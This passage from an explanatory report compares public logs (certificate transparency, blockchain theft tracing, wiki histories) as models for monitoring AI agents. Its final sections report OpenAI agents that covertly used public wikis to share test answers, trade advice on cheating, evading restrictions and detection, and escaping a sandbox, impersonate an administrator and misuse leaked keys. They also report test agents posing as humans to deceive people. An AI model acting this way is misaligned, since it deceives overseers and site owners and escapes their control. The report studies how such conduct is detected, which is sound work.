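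A newer format, Static CT, stores the log as ordinary files of 256 items each, which are cheap to copy and distribute. The log adds a certificate before returning the receipt, so the receipt is no longer a promise to add it later. Filippo Valsorda, who also built the key directory with three witnesses, proposed the design in 2023. His first Static CT log costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of security news.

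The move to the new log format is well advanced. Let's Encrypt planned to shut its old-format logs on 28 February 2026, and almost half of the logs for certificates that expire in early 2027 use the new format. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, counted three operators whose new-format logs Chrome accepted in November 2025, with more on the way. DeBlasio also proposed that Chrome stop requiring a receipt from an old-format log, in which case a monitor that cannot read the new files would miss some certificates. Many large monitors had adapted by then, but the search service MerkleMap objected in *Static Certificate Transparency* that the format lacks basic functions and that Chrome was using its market position to push it through.

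Log operators include Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt, along with newcomers such as Valsorda's Geomys and the much smaller IPng Networks. Several of them are also certificate authorities, and Google makes the browser whose policy determines which logs count. The cheaper format may attract more independent operators.

Protection against split views depends largely on having several operators and on checks by Google. Chrome used to require a receipt from a Google log for every certificate. In April 2022 it replaced this requirement with the rule about two different operators, as *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced. Google also tests whether logs look the same from every point of view, and Chrome has audited receipts since 2021. But a receipt is only a signature, and Hardenize, a security company, points out that an authority and two log operators could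 in theory collude to produce receipts for a certificate they never publish. Countersignatures from independent witnesses would make a split view harder to maintain, but Chrome's rule does not require them.

### What agents' actions lack

Certificate Transparency depends on a few browser makers, whose software stands between certificates and most of the people who rely on them. Google could impose logging because so many people use Chrome. For agents, the nearest equivalent to a browser maker is whoever carries out the agent's request. A cloud host could refuse to delete data for an agent that did not present a receipt from a public log, and a bank could do the same with payments. However, the host would first have to know that the request came from an agent, which Railway's system could not tell in the PocketOS case. If the host demanded receipts from everybody instead, it might lose customers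 to less strict competitors.

Certificates also have a uniform format, with the domain, the authority and the dates in known places, and even so Cloudflare's monitor overlooked the ones for numeric addresses. An agent's action might be a payment, a wiki edit or a command that makes sense only to someone who knows the system it ran on. Finally, each certificate names a domain whose owner knows which certificates they ordered and has good reason to object to any others. Agents' actions vary in how far they share these features:

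| Item | Who could refuse it if unlogged | How uniform the entry is | Who has reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Browsers, which already do | Very | The domain's owner |
| Payment by an agent | The bank or payment service | Fairly: payer, recipient, amount | The payer and the recipient |
| Deletion of data at a cloud host | The host | Different at each host | The data's owner |
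| Command on the operator's own machine | Nobody outside | Hardly at all | Often only the operator |

Payments are the closest parallel to certificates, because an account holder can recognise a payment they did not authorise. Someone tricked into approving a payment would see nothing unusual in its entry, but a stranger might notice the same recipient in hundreds of other entries.

Public readers also have more time to catch a bad certificate than to catch some harmful agent actions. A certificate can remain valid for months, and Fina's were issued for a year, so revoking one late may still prevent an attack. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database finished in nine seconds, before even the fastest reader in the decoy experiment would have seen the entry. Public readers have a better chance of limiting the damage when an agent's misuse continues for weeks, as a scam might, and someone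 can still stop it.

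## Blockchains: tracing thefts on a ledger everyone can read

Thieves can take cryptocurrency in minutes, but they usually need days or months to turn it into money they can spend safely, and most of their transfers along the way are public. Blockchains therefore show what outsiders can do about misuse that lasts long enough for them to respond. They are also more complete than the logs that agent operators keep, because a transfer of bitcoin takes effect only when it enters the ledger. (Transfers inside an exchange's own books, and on some side networks, never appear there.)

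Most of the figures on these thefts come from companies that sell tracing services. Chainalysis, Elliptic, TRM Labs and Global Ledger all benefit if theft looks like a growing problem that their products can solve, and outsiders can rarely check their methods. The other figures come from victims, governments and academics.

### How investigators link addresses

A blockchain lists addresses instead of people. An address is like an account number, except that anyone can create one for free without giving a name. Bitcoin users often create a new one for each transaction, according to *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021).

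Paying in bitcoin is a little like paying with banknotes. The payer has to spend the whole of an earlier receipt and gets the excess back as change, often at a new address. Suppose these three transactions appear on the ledger, ignoring fees:

| Transaction | Paid from | Paid to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (3 bitcoin) and B (4) | S (5) and C (2) |
| 2 | C (2) | R (0.5) and D (1.5) |
| 3 | D (1.5) and E (4) | X (5.5) |

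An investigator might reason as follows:

1. Transaction 1 spends from A and B together. That takes the secret keys to both, so the same person probably holds them. This is the *shared-input rule*.
2. S has received many payments before, while C is new. S is probably a shop and C the payer's change. The same reasoning, called *change detection*, adds D in transaction 2.
3. Transaction 3 spends from D and E together, so the shared-input rule adds E.
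4. X appears on a list of *tags*, which are addresses with known owners. It belongs to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The exchange knows which customer the deposit was for, and police can demand the name.

The investigator now has a cluster of five addresses and one name. But suppose C belonged to a friend whom the payer owed 2 bitcoin. Then D, E and the exchange account are also the friend's, and police will question the wrong person even though every entry on the ledger is genuine.

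Most of the stolen money described in this section passed through Ethereum, which keeps a running balance for each address. An ordinary Ethereum payment has one sender and no change, so neither rule applies. Investigators instead follow the transfers and look for habits, such as how someone funds a new address before using it.

### How often the links are wrong

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) finds that simple rules like these work very well in practice, partly because people carelessly reuse addresses and combine money from several of them when they don't need to. The shared-input rule fails when people deliberately pay together in a single transaction, called a coinjoin.

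Change detection is more fragile. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues tested it in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), for which they also made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to collect tags. They counted a guess as wrong if the supposed change address later received another payment, since a wallet would normally use such an address only once. By that measure, 13% of the first guesses were wrong. Allowing for one gambling site's unusual payment pattern reduced this to 1%, and waiting a week before each guess reduced it to 0.17%. The remaining errors still merged several large exchanges and payment services with Silk Road, an illegal market, into one enormous cluster, so the researchers had to tighten the rule again.

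Small error rates add up over a long trail. If each guess has a 0.17% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a trail of 100 guesses has about a 16% chance of containing at least one error. At 1% per guess, the chance is 63%. The test missed wrong guesses that later payments did not expose, so the true error rates were probably higher.

A better test would compare clusters with records of who owned the addresses, but researchers seldom have such records. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) built a large set of transactions in which later activity on the blockchain indicated which output was the change. This allows a fairer comparison of different rules, but it still depends on inference. Many other studies take their tags from the website WalletExplorer. *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023) also uses it and acknowledges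 that the tags may not all be correct. Most clusters have no tag, so investigators often know that the same person controlled a hundred addresses without knowing who it was.

An American court has accepted this kind of evidence without a measured error rate. Prosecutors used Chainalysis's software against Roman Sterlingov, whom they accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a service for hiding the origin of bitcoin. In 2023, a Chainalysis investigator testified that she knew of no scientific evidence for the software's accuracy. Judge Randolph Moss still admitted the analysis in February 2024, and a jury convicted Sterlingov the next month. The prosecution also had account records from exchanges, so the verdict did not depend on clustering alone. Volunteers who accuse an operator based only on a ledger would usually have no such records.

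### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, mostly in ether, Ethereum's currency. They had tampered with the software that staff used to approve transfers, so the staff unknowingly signed away control of a wallet.

Outside researchers reported identifying the first addresses involved within 18 minutes, according to the security company Hacken. TRM Labs' *TRM Links North Korea to Record $1.5 Billion Record Hack* (2025) appeared the same day. Arkham Intelligence, another tracing firm, had offered a reward for identifying the thieves, and that day it credited ZachXBT, a pseudonymous independent investigator, with doing so. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), published five days after the theft, listed about 50 addresses and asked companies to block payments from them, but gave no evidence that North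 Korea was responsible.

Bybit also offered the public a bounty. According to ForkLog, it reviewed 5,443 reports in the first 60 days and judged only 70 credible, about one in 78. It paid $2.3 million to 12 contributors. The largest contribution came from Mantle, a blockchain network that helped block $42 million. The frozen funds totalled roughly $54 million at the time, so one organisation with the power to stop a transfer apparently accounted for most of them, rather than the wider public.

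Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published two summaries of where the money was:

| Date | Traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

In that month, about $280 million became untraceable and about $4 million more was frozen. Money described as "traceable" was not necessarily recoverable either. By April the thieves had converted most of the ether to bitcoin and spread about $960 million of it across 35,772 wallets, which nobody could block even though their transactions were public.

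The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* reports that more than 80% of the money was gone within six months. In August 2026, almost 18 months after the theft, Bybit (2026) announced that it had recovered $48.4 million and that another $30.5 million was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and other companies. Together, these amounts are about 5% of the loss.

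The announcement also described a court order that Bybit obtained through a new use of tracing. A federal court in Washington prohibited the transfer of identified stolen assets, even though Bybit could not name the people holding them and had to sue them as "John Does". A court can therefore act on an address before anyone has linked it to a person. But the order works only where a company obeys it. Bybit does not say how the court weighed the tracing evidence.

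The public record also put pressure on services that helped the thieves. Elliptic traced about $200 million to eXch, an exchange that did not check its customers' identities. The exchange announced its closure in April 2025 after the accusations, and German authorities later dismantled it.

### Binance, October 2026

The theft from Binance, the world's largest exchange, was more than four times as large. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion, most of it in roughly 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), drawing on TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze 971 million of its dollar tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and that Circle froze 823 million of its own three minutes later. These tokens, called *stablecoins*, are meant to stay worth a dollar each, and their issuers can block any address that holds them. Nobody can block bitcoin or ether this way, and the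 thieves still held about $2.4 billion in those two currencies.

Attribution was again fast. Within a day, TRM Labs, Elliptic and Chainalysis had all blamed North Korea. The FBI did so on 31 October (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) explains that the firms recognise how North Korean hackers fund wallets, test transfers and launder the proceeds. Elliptic also linked one destination wallet to an earlier theft from another exchange, Bitget. The three firms read the same ledger and look for similar habits, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between three independent investigations. The attribution also identifies a group, whose members remain out of reach.

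The laundering was too fast for a volunteer to follow by hand. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, cites Elliptic's count of about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with the money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. Simple screening also fails at this speed, because a wallet that passes a check can receive stolen money hours later.

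Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that this group quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. On the ledger, this handover looks much like another transfer between the thieves' own wallets, so observers may have been watching the launderers rather than the thieves.

In the first days, security experts estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen. On 12 November, the US government put the amount at $2.7 billion and had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it, as Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*. Ten days later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the frozen total at $2.85 billion. It also cited Elliptic's finding that $149 million in bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, while $2.35 billion remained in wallets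 linked to the theft.

| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| Tracing firms name North Korea | Same day | Within a day |
| FBI names North Korea | After 5 days | After 2 days |
| Share frozen after three to four weeks | 3.5% | About 45% |

The two ledgers were equally public, and in both cases outsiders found the thieves' addresses within minutes or hours. The last row differs mainly because the thieves stole different assets. Much of Binance's loss was in stablecoins, whose issuers could act within the hour, whereas Bybit lost mostly ether.

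Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it. Issuers can destroy frozen stablecoins and create replacements for the victim, so White expected Binance to recover about $2.4 billion this way. Other freezes leave the money in a wallet that only the thief can open, where nobody can use it. When the government seizes funds, a judge normally decides who has a legitimate claim to them, according to AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). By 22 November, Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered.

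The public ledger was little help in finding out how the thieves got in. Binance first blamed an engineer's laptop, then found more points of entry. Its chief executive said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Those traces were in Binance's private systems, and the session records that explained Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer were similarly private.

### Seconds to stop an attack, and strangers who copy it

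Some thefts can be spotted before they happen. Many blockchains run programs that hold customers' money and lend or exchange it under fixed rules, with no staff to approve each payment. An attacker who finds a mistake in such a program often has to put an attack program on the blockchain before running it. In between, anyone can read the attack program and, in principle, intervene.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2023) studied 181 attacks from April 2018 to April 2022 in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*. In 103 of them, a little over half, the attacker used more than one transaction, which left defenders some time for a rescue. The others left no time. The 103 cases are an upper limit on what rescuers could have achieved, because someone would also have had to recognise the attack program and have a way to protect the money.

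One way to stop a theft is to carry out the attack first and return the money. In March 2023, the security company BlockSec noticed that an attacker's attempts on ParaSpace, a lending service, were failing. It copied the attack, took about $5 million and returned it. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that copies attacks automatically by reading transactions still waiting to enter the ledger. In a test on a year of past data, the tool could have copied 13 known attacks on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain before they took effect.

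A thief could use the same tool just as well. Qin and colleagues calculated that copying strangers' profitable transactions, most of which were not attacks, could have earned about $149 million on Ethereum and $43 million on BNB Smart Chain in that year. These figures assume no competition from other copiers, so actual profits would have been lower.

People can copy attacks without special tools. In August 2022, an attacker found a mistake in Nomad, a *bridge* for moving money between blockchains. Others saw the first successful transactions and repeated them with their own addresses. The bridge lost about $190 million to hundreds of addresses within hours. Some people returned what they had taken, saying they had meant to protect it, but until then their ledger entries looked the same as the thieves'.

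A public ledger of agents' actions could spread attacks in the same way if it showed exactly how an agent had broken into a system. Publishing entries after a delay would give the victim time to fix the weakness, but volunteers would detect problems later by the same amount of time.

Most victims of cryptocurrency theft react too late even without such a delay. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) traced 255 thefts and found that in about 76% of them, the thieves had moved the money before anyone publicly reported the theft. In about a fifth, all the money had by then reached an exchange or a service that obscures its origin, where the firm stops tracing. But the thieves' average head start over the first public report fell from about 23 hours in the first half of 2025 to 11 hours in the second. Only about 7% of the stolen money was returned.

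### Theft totals and deterrence

Losses from theft have gone up and down as tracing has improved, though they might be expected to fall if tracing deterred theft. Fortune (2023) reports that hackers stole nearly $4 billion in 2022, a record at the time, and attributes the decline in 2023 largely to lower cryptocurrency prices. Chainalysis put losses in 2024 at $2.2 billion, about 20% more than the year before, according to SecurityWeek.

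The direction of the trend after that depends on whose figures one uses and on a single theft:

| | Chainalysis | Global Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.2 billion | $1.94 billion |
| 2025 | Over $3.4 billion | $4.04 billion |
| 2025 without Bybit | About $2.0 billion | About $2.6 billion |

Excluding Bybit, Chainalysis's figures fall slightly, while Global Ledger's rise by about a third. In 2026, the Binance theft alone exceeded either firm's total for 2025.

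North Korea accounts for much of the stolen money. Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026 to its hackers, and says the average loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million. A report by UN member states, which unlike Chainalysis do not sell tracing services, put the total at $2.837 billion for the 21 months to September 2025, according to The Daily Hodl's *North Korea Steals $2,837,000,000 in Bitcoin and Crypto in 21 Months* (2025). That count may not be fully independent, because governments and tracing firms cooperate closely.

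The number of attacks would be a better guide to deterrence than the amount stolen, but the firms' evidence on that is mixed. In spring 2026, TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) reported that North Korea was carrying out a few precisely targeted operations each year, and that their frequency had not increased. Two thefts in April accounted for 3% of the year's incidents by then and 76% of the losses, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026). But Elliptic recorded twice as many exploits in January 2026 as in January 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026).

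These totals cannot show how many thefts tracing has prevented, because they include only thefts that happened. Losses might have been far higher without public ledgers, since ordinary criminals who live where police can arrest them may well have decided against stealing money that everyone can follow. The totals show only that tracing has not deterred North Korea enough to stop it.

That is what Becker's condition would predict. North Korean hackers work for a state that will not hand them over, so the expected penalty for being named is close to zero, and they risk losing only the proceeds. After freezes of about $2.85 billion, the Binance thieves or their launderers still had about $3.5 billion, more than twice the entire Bybit theft. An anonymous fraudster running an AI agent from an uncooperative country would be in a similar position, while a registered company with customers and a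 bank account would have much more to fear from a public ledger.

### Mixers, sanctions and displacement

Tracing has changed how thieves launder money, but its effect on how much they steal is unknown. A *mixer* pools cryptocurrency from many people and pays it out to new addresses, so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the mixer Blender in May 2022 and on a larger one, Tornado Cash, that August, citing North Korean use of both. Chainalysis found that deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the next 30 days.

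North Korea's hackers moved to a mixer called Sinbad. The United States seized Sinbad's website and sanctioned the mixer in November 2023. By March 2024, according to Elliptic, the hackers had gone back to Tornado Cash, which runs as a program on the blockchain and has no website or server that police could seize to stop it. This is a plain case of displacement, in which the same group kept stealing and changed only the service it used.

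The sanctions may still have made laundering harder. Honest users are more likely than thieves to obey them, which leaves a smaller pool where stolen money is easier to pick out. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. Global Ledger reports that the mixer's share of cases then rose from 42.9% in the first half of the year to 74.3% in the second, which suggests that the sanctions had discouraged some thieves from using it. But the size of that change is doubtful, because the same report gives 41.57% for the whole year, which is lower than both halves.

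In 2025, thieves sent over $2 billion through bridges between blockchains, more than three times as much as through mixers and similar services, according to Global Ledger. Some bridges screen transactions for stolen money, but many run automatically and cannot refuse a customer. After the Binance theft, several such platforms argued that they could not block anyone, even though the FBI had published the thieves' addresses.

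Laundering has also become slower. Global Ledger found that thieves took an average of 10.6 days to move all the money in the second half of 2025, compared with about 8 days in the first. The firm credits better monitoring, which it says forces thieves to move smaller amounts in more steps. That is plausible, but two half-years with different thefts are weak evidence, and some thieves may be waiting for investigators to lose interest.

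Professional money laundering has also grown. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the $82 billion laundered in cryptocurrency in 2025. These networks used nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier, though part of that increase may reflect better detection of wallets that already existed.

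If Barnhart is right that these launderers buy stolen funds outright, the launderers, rather than the hackers, lose money when the funds are later frozen. They should then offer less for stolen funds in future, so tracing could make theft less profitable even if no thief is caught. A falling price for stolen cryptocurrency would be better evidence of deterrence than any count of thefts, but launderers do not publish what they pay.

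## Wikis: volunteers watching bots and finding stray AI agents

Readers of a wiki can repair damage themselves, whereas anyone can follow stolen bitcoin from wallet to wallet but only an exchange, a token issuer or a court can act on it. Wiki software keeps a history of each page, so a volunteer who finds a bad edit can restore the previous version in seconds without knowing who made the edit. The response delay can be very short, but the detection delay still depends on whether anyone is reading the page.

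### How Wikipedia supervises its bots

Simple programs have edited Wikipedia for more than twenty years, mostly doing repetitive work such as fixing links. Wikipedia allows them if their operators disclose them and volunteer editors approve them, as Greig explains in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). On the English-language edition, the operator first describes the task to a panel of volunteers called the Bot Approvals Group, which usually asks for a short trial. An approved bot has its own account, whose page names the operator, and any administrator can block it. A volunteer who sees a bad edit by an approved bot knows at once which program made it and who has to fix it.

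Operators who never apply avoid all of this. Their programs can edit from ordinary accounts, and the page history then looks the same as it would for a person, so volunteers have to recognise these programs by what they do.

Even in Wikipedia's early years, volunteers quickly undid obvious damage. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004), in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors*, examined page histories and found that half of all mass deletions, which remove most of a page, lasted less than three minutes. Mass deletions lasted several days on average because a few went unnoticed for a very long time.

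Software now catches much of the crudest vandalism before a person sees it. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied what happened when one of these programs, ClueBot NG, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. During the outages, bad edits lasted almost twice as long before anyone undid them. Editors undid a smaller share of edits at the time, but eventually got to the ones they had missed.

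Volunteers could therefore stand in for the program, but more slowly. The delay is tolerable for an encyclopedia, because an editor can restore a spoiled article at any time. It would be more serious in a ledger of payments, where an hour's delay can make the money impossible to recover. Wikipedia also has far more regular readers than a new ledger of agents' actions could expect, and its volunteers are already under pressure. An article by Ryan McGrady that Techdirt republished in July 2026 connects 20 million bans on the site with the strain on them.

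### AI agents on Wikipedia

A program can recognise an obscenity or a blanked page more easily than a fluent paragraph with an invented source. Wikipedia's editors responded to AI-generated text with stricter rules. In August 2025, 404 Media reported that the English edition would let administrators immediately delete articles with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, instead of waiting for the usual week of discussion. On 20 March 2026, editors voted 40 to 2 to ban AI-generated text from articles, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*.

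Around the same time, editors blocked an AI agent called Tom, which then published blog posts complaining about how they had treated it. Its operator, Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction, Gizmodo reports, and objected to the editors' attempts to halt the agent and find out who was running it. He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The edit history could show what Tom had changed on Wikipedia but not how much of this was Jacobs's idea, which came out because a journalist asked him.

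Tom was an easy case. Ilyas Lebleu, one of the editors, told reporters they were lucky that the agent had operated in the open. If it had said nothing about itself and written plausible text, the volunteers would have had only its style to judge by.

OpenAI's agents were also active on Wikimedia's sites, but nobody said so publicly for months. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that none of the edits were on pages visible to general readers and that almost all were tests. Some were potentially malicious attempts to misuse a citation tool. Agents also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking service the foundation hosts.

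The agents' heaviest use of the sites did not change any pages. Greig reports that they crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. The foundation made its announcement more than four months after that outage. It found no evidence that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate with one another.

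This is a poor result for one of the internet's most closely watched public records, though the circumstances partly explain it. Test edits on obscure pages don't harm readers, so few volunteers would have had reason to check them. Page histories also don't record who reads a page or how often. The foundation needed its own investigation to connect the activity to OpenAI, which it began only after outsiders had found similar agents elsewhere. It complained about the effort this took and said smaller organisations may not have the resources to do the same.

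### Eighteen thousand posts on a dormant wiki

The discovery that prompted Wikimedia's investigation came from DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers that hardly anyone still used. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the timeline that four outside researchers worked out:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different wiki |
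| 24 May | Agents start posting collections of links on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and clears them away as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and start making backup copies |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |

The agents seem to have been taking timed tests, and they left one another answers so that they could finish sooner. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, adds that the agents also exchanged advice on cheating, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection. Some agents tried to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered this attempted hacking, but OpenAI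 disputed that description.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) says the tests probably measured hacking ability, whereas Willison thinks the agents were doing some kind of web research. The surviving page names and messages fit his explanation better because they concern subjects such as construction wages and cancer statistics in Iowa. If he is right, the agents broke rules while doing ordinary research.

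The moderator detected the problem nine days after the first posts on DSEWiki, which is quick for a dormant site. As the only watcher, the moderator did not face the volunteer's dilemma, in which each reader waits for another to act, but had too much work for one person. According to mobiFlip's *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* (2026), the agents at times created about 400 pages a day and an administrator deleted about 100. At those rates, a week of posting would leave 2,100 pages, which would take three more weeks to delete after the agents stopped. During the busiest week, the agents made more than one edit a minute, day and night.

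Nothing suggests that the moderator knew these were AI agents or told anyone outside the site. Thousands of link-filled pages look like spam to a person cleaning an old wiki, and deleting spam is the right response. But deletion stopped only some of the misuse and did not warn other websites.

Outsiders recognised the agents in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, had started searching the web for stray agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of websites might let agents leave messages, and used a script to explore its suggestions. Stan (2026) emphasises in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no automated monitor raised an alarm and nobody tipped the researchers off. The two published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message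 board* with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen on 4 September, 103 days after the first posts on DSEWiki.

The posts had been public throughout, but people had no reason to look for them until the Hugging Face attack, and they did not know where to look. The certificates that Fina issued for Cloudflare's address went unchallenged in the public logs for even longer.

### Reconciling the numbers

News reports disagree on the number of posts. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki, while Ars Technica and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, give about 18,000. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, explains most of the difference. The agents made about 18,000 posts across all the sites in the researchers' original report, about 17,000 of them on DSEWiki. "More than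 15,000" is therefore correct but low, and 18,000 is slightly too high for the German wiki alone.

The reported duration ranges from one month to two, even though everyone relied on the same researchers. Fortune (2026) and Stan give the longest figure. Each version matches a different choice of first and last day in the timeline:

| Reported duration | Source | Dates that would fit |
|---|---|---|
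| A month | mobiFlip | 24 May to 22 June (29 days) |
| Six weeks | Ars Technica | 24 May to 2 July (39 days) |
| Roughly two months | Fortune, Stan | 11 May to 2 July (52 days) |

Even the longest of these probably understates how long the activity lasted. Slade Byrd told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, that later discoveries pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report.

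The number of agents is less certain than the number of posts. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different names, or about five posts per name. Names are a poor way to count agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same name. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) refers to thousands of agents. That may well be right, but only OpenAI's records could confirm it.

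### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

The researchers first had to show that the posts came from AI agents. The posts appeared faster than any person could write them and were mostly about the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests. Their writers also called themselves and one another agents. Together, this evidence is convincing, because a human prankster would have had little reason to spend weeks solving problems about wage data on an abandoned wiki.

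Connecting the agents to OpenAI was harder. About half chose names that suggested a link with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type such a name. From 26 May, some of the agents falsely used the name of one of the site's administrators when making edits, according to the researchers' report, as quoted by Techdirt.

Public server logs provided evidence that was harder to fake. They showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other customers use Azure too, so this was consistent with OpenAI's involvement but not specific to it. The researchers also observed repeated visits by OpenAI employees, which they considered a strong sign of a connection. Seetharaman and Satter place these visits after the episode, so the employees might also have come to read about someone else's agents.

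Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's. The company at first declined to comment because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication. It confirmed its role on 5 September, a day after publication and less than two weeks after the discovery. The public record had supported only a strong suspicion. Confirmation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a small operator with no reputation to protect could have stayed silent.

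The edit history also did not show why the posting stopped. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If it did so because of the wiki, somebody at the company knew about the problem more than ten weeks before the public did. Seetharaman and Satter say only that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". The test could instead have ended on schedule. The burst of new edits on 1 July fits either explanation, since OpenAI might have started another test without fixing the problem or without knowing about it.

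Willison also asks how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki, another question only OpenAI can answer. The agents may have searched for suitable sites independently and found the same one, or later versions of the model may have learned in training where to go. The second would be more worrying, because later agents could repeat the misuse without having to rediscover it. The posts alone do not show which explanation is right.

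### Swarmchasers

The researchers published the posts they had collected, and strangers began using them within hours. Willison turned the data into a 68-megabyte database that anyone could search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same signs, such as odd names and repeated phrases. Within a few hours, he was sharing more sites. Commenters on the researchers' report also shared more sites, and one started a group for the search on the chat service Discord.

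Wiedermann-Möller belongs to a Discord group called Swarmchasers. By 10 September, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios. Nolan had counted at least 12 the day before, and the original researchers had added 10 to their report. These lists probably overlap a good deal, so adding them together would likely count some sites more than once.

Most of the finds were small, often only a handful of posts. Agents made almost 30 edits between May and July to a wiki that a high-school teacher had built for a chemistry class. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the cancer statistics task. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to get data from an FBI site. The data were public crime statistics, so the agents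 had bypassed limits on automated use but had not entered a private database.

DeGraff also found traces at Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and a public page of visitor statistics had recorded their crime-data queries along with somebody's access key. The university had in effect unintentionally kept a small public log of agents' actions, which gave DeGraff good evidence but also exposed a working key to anyone who viewed the page.

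Axios reported that much of the activity had no independent confirmation and that most of the new sites had no proven link to any company. Volunteers could read the messages but not tell who was running the agents. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Similar wording links two sites to each other, but it links them to a company only if someone has already identified the company behind one of them. It is also weaker evidence for anything posted after 4 September, because by then anyone could copy the agents' names and phrases.

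Dates in a page history would help exclude imitators if they were reliable, but an ordinary wiki's administrator can change or remove entries without leaving outsiders any proof. Even honest administrators destroy evidence when they clean up. One commenter on the researchers' report wanted a wider search so that volunteers could copy the posts before site owners or the agents removed them. Volunteers could publish a hash of each copy to show later that they had not altered it.

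The search continued to produce results after the initial attention in September. According to Greig, researchers reported in the week before Wikimedia's announcement that OpenAI agents had scraped data from the websites of more than 50 companies and public bodies over six months. This activity extended far beyond the dormant wikis and had continued for months before outsiders described it.

All these methods find agents that resemble known ones. The agents on DSEWiki wrote thousands of messages in public, and half of them used names that pointed to their developer. They discussed how to avoid being caught, but most did little to hide what they were. An agent that made one edit under a plausible human name would match none of the fingerprints. This concern is realistic because Techdirt reports that agents in cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute created fake human identities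 and used them to deceive people.

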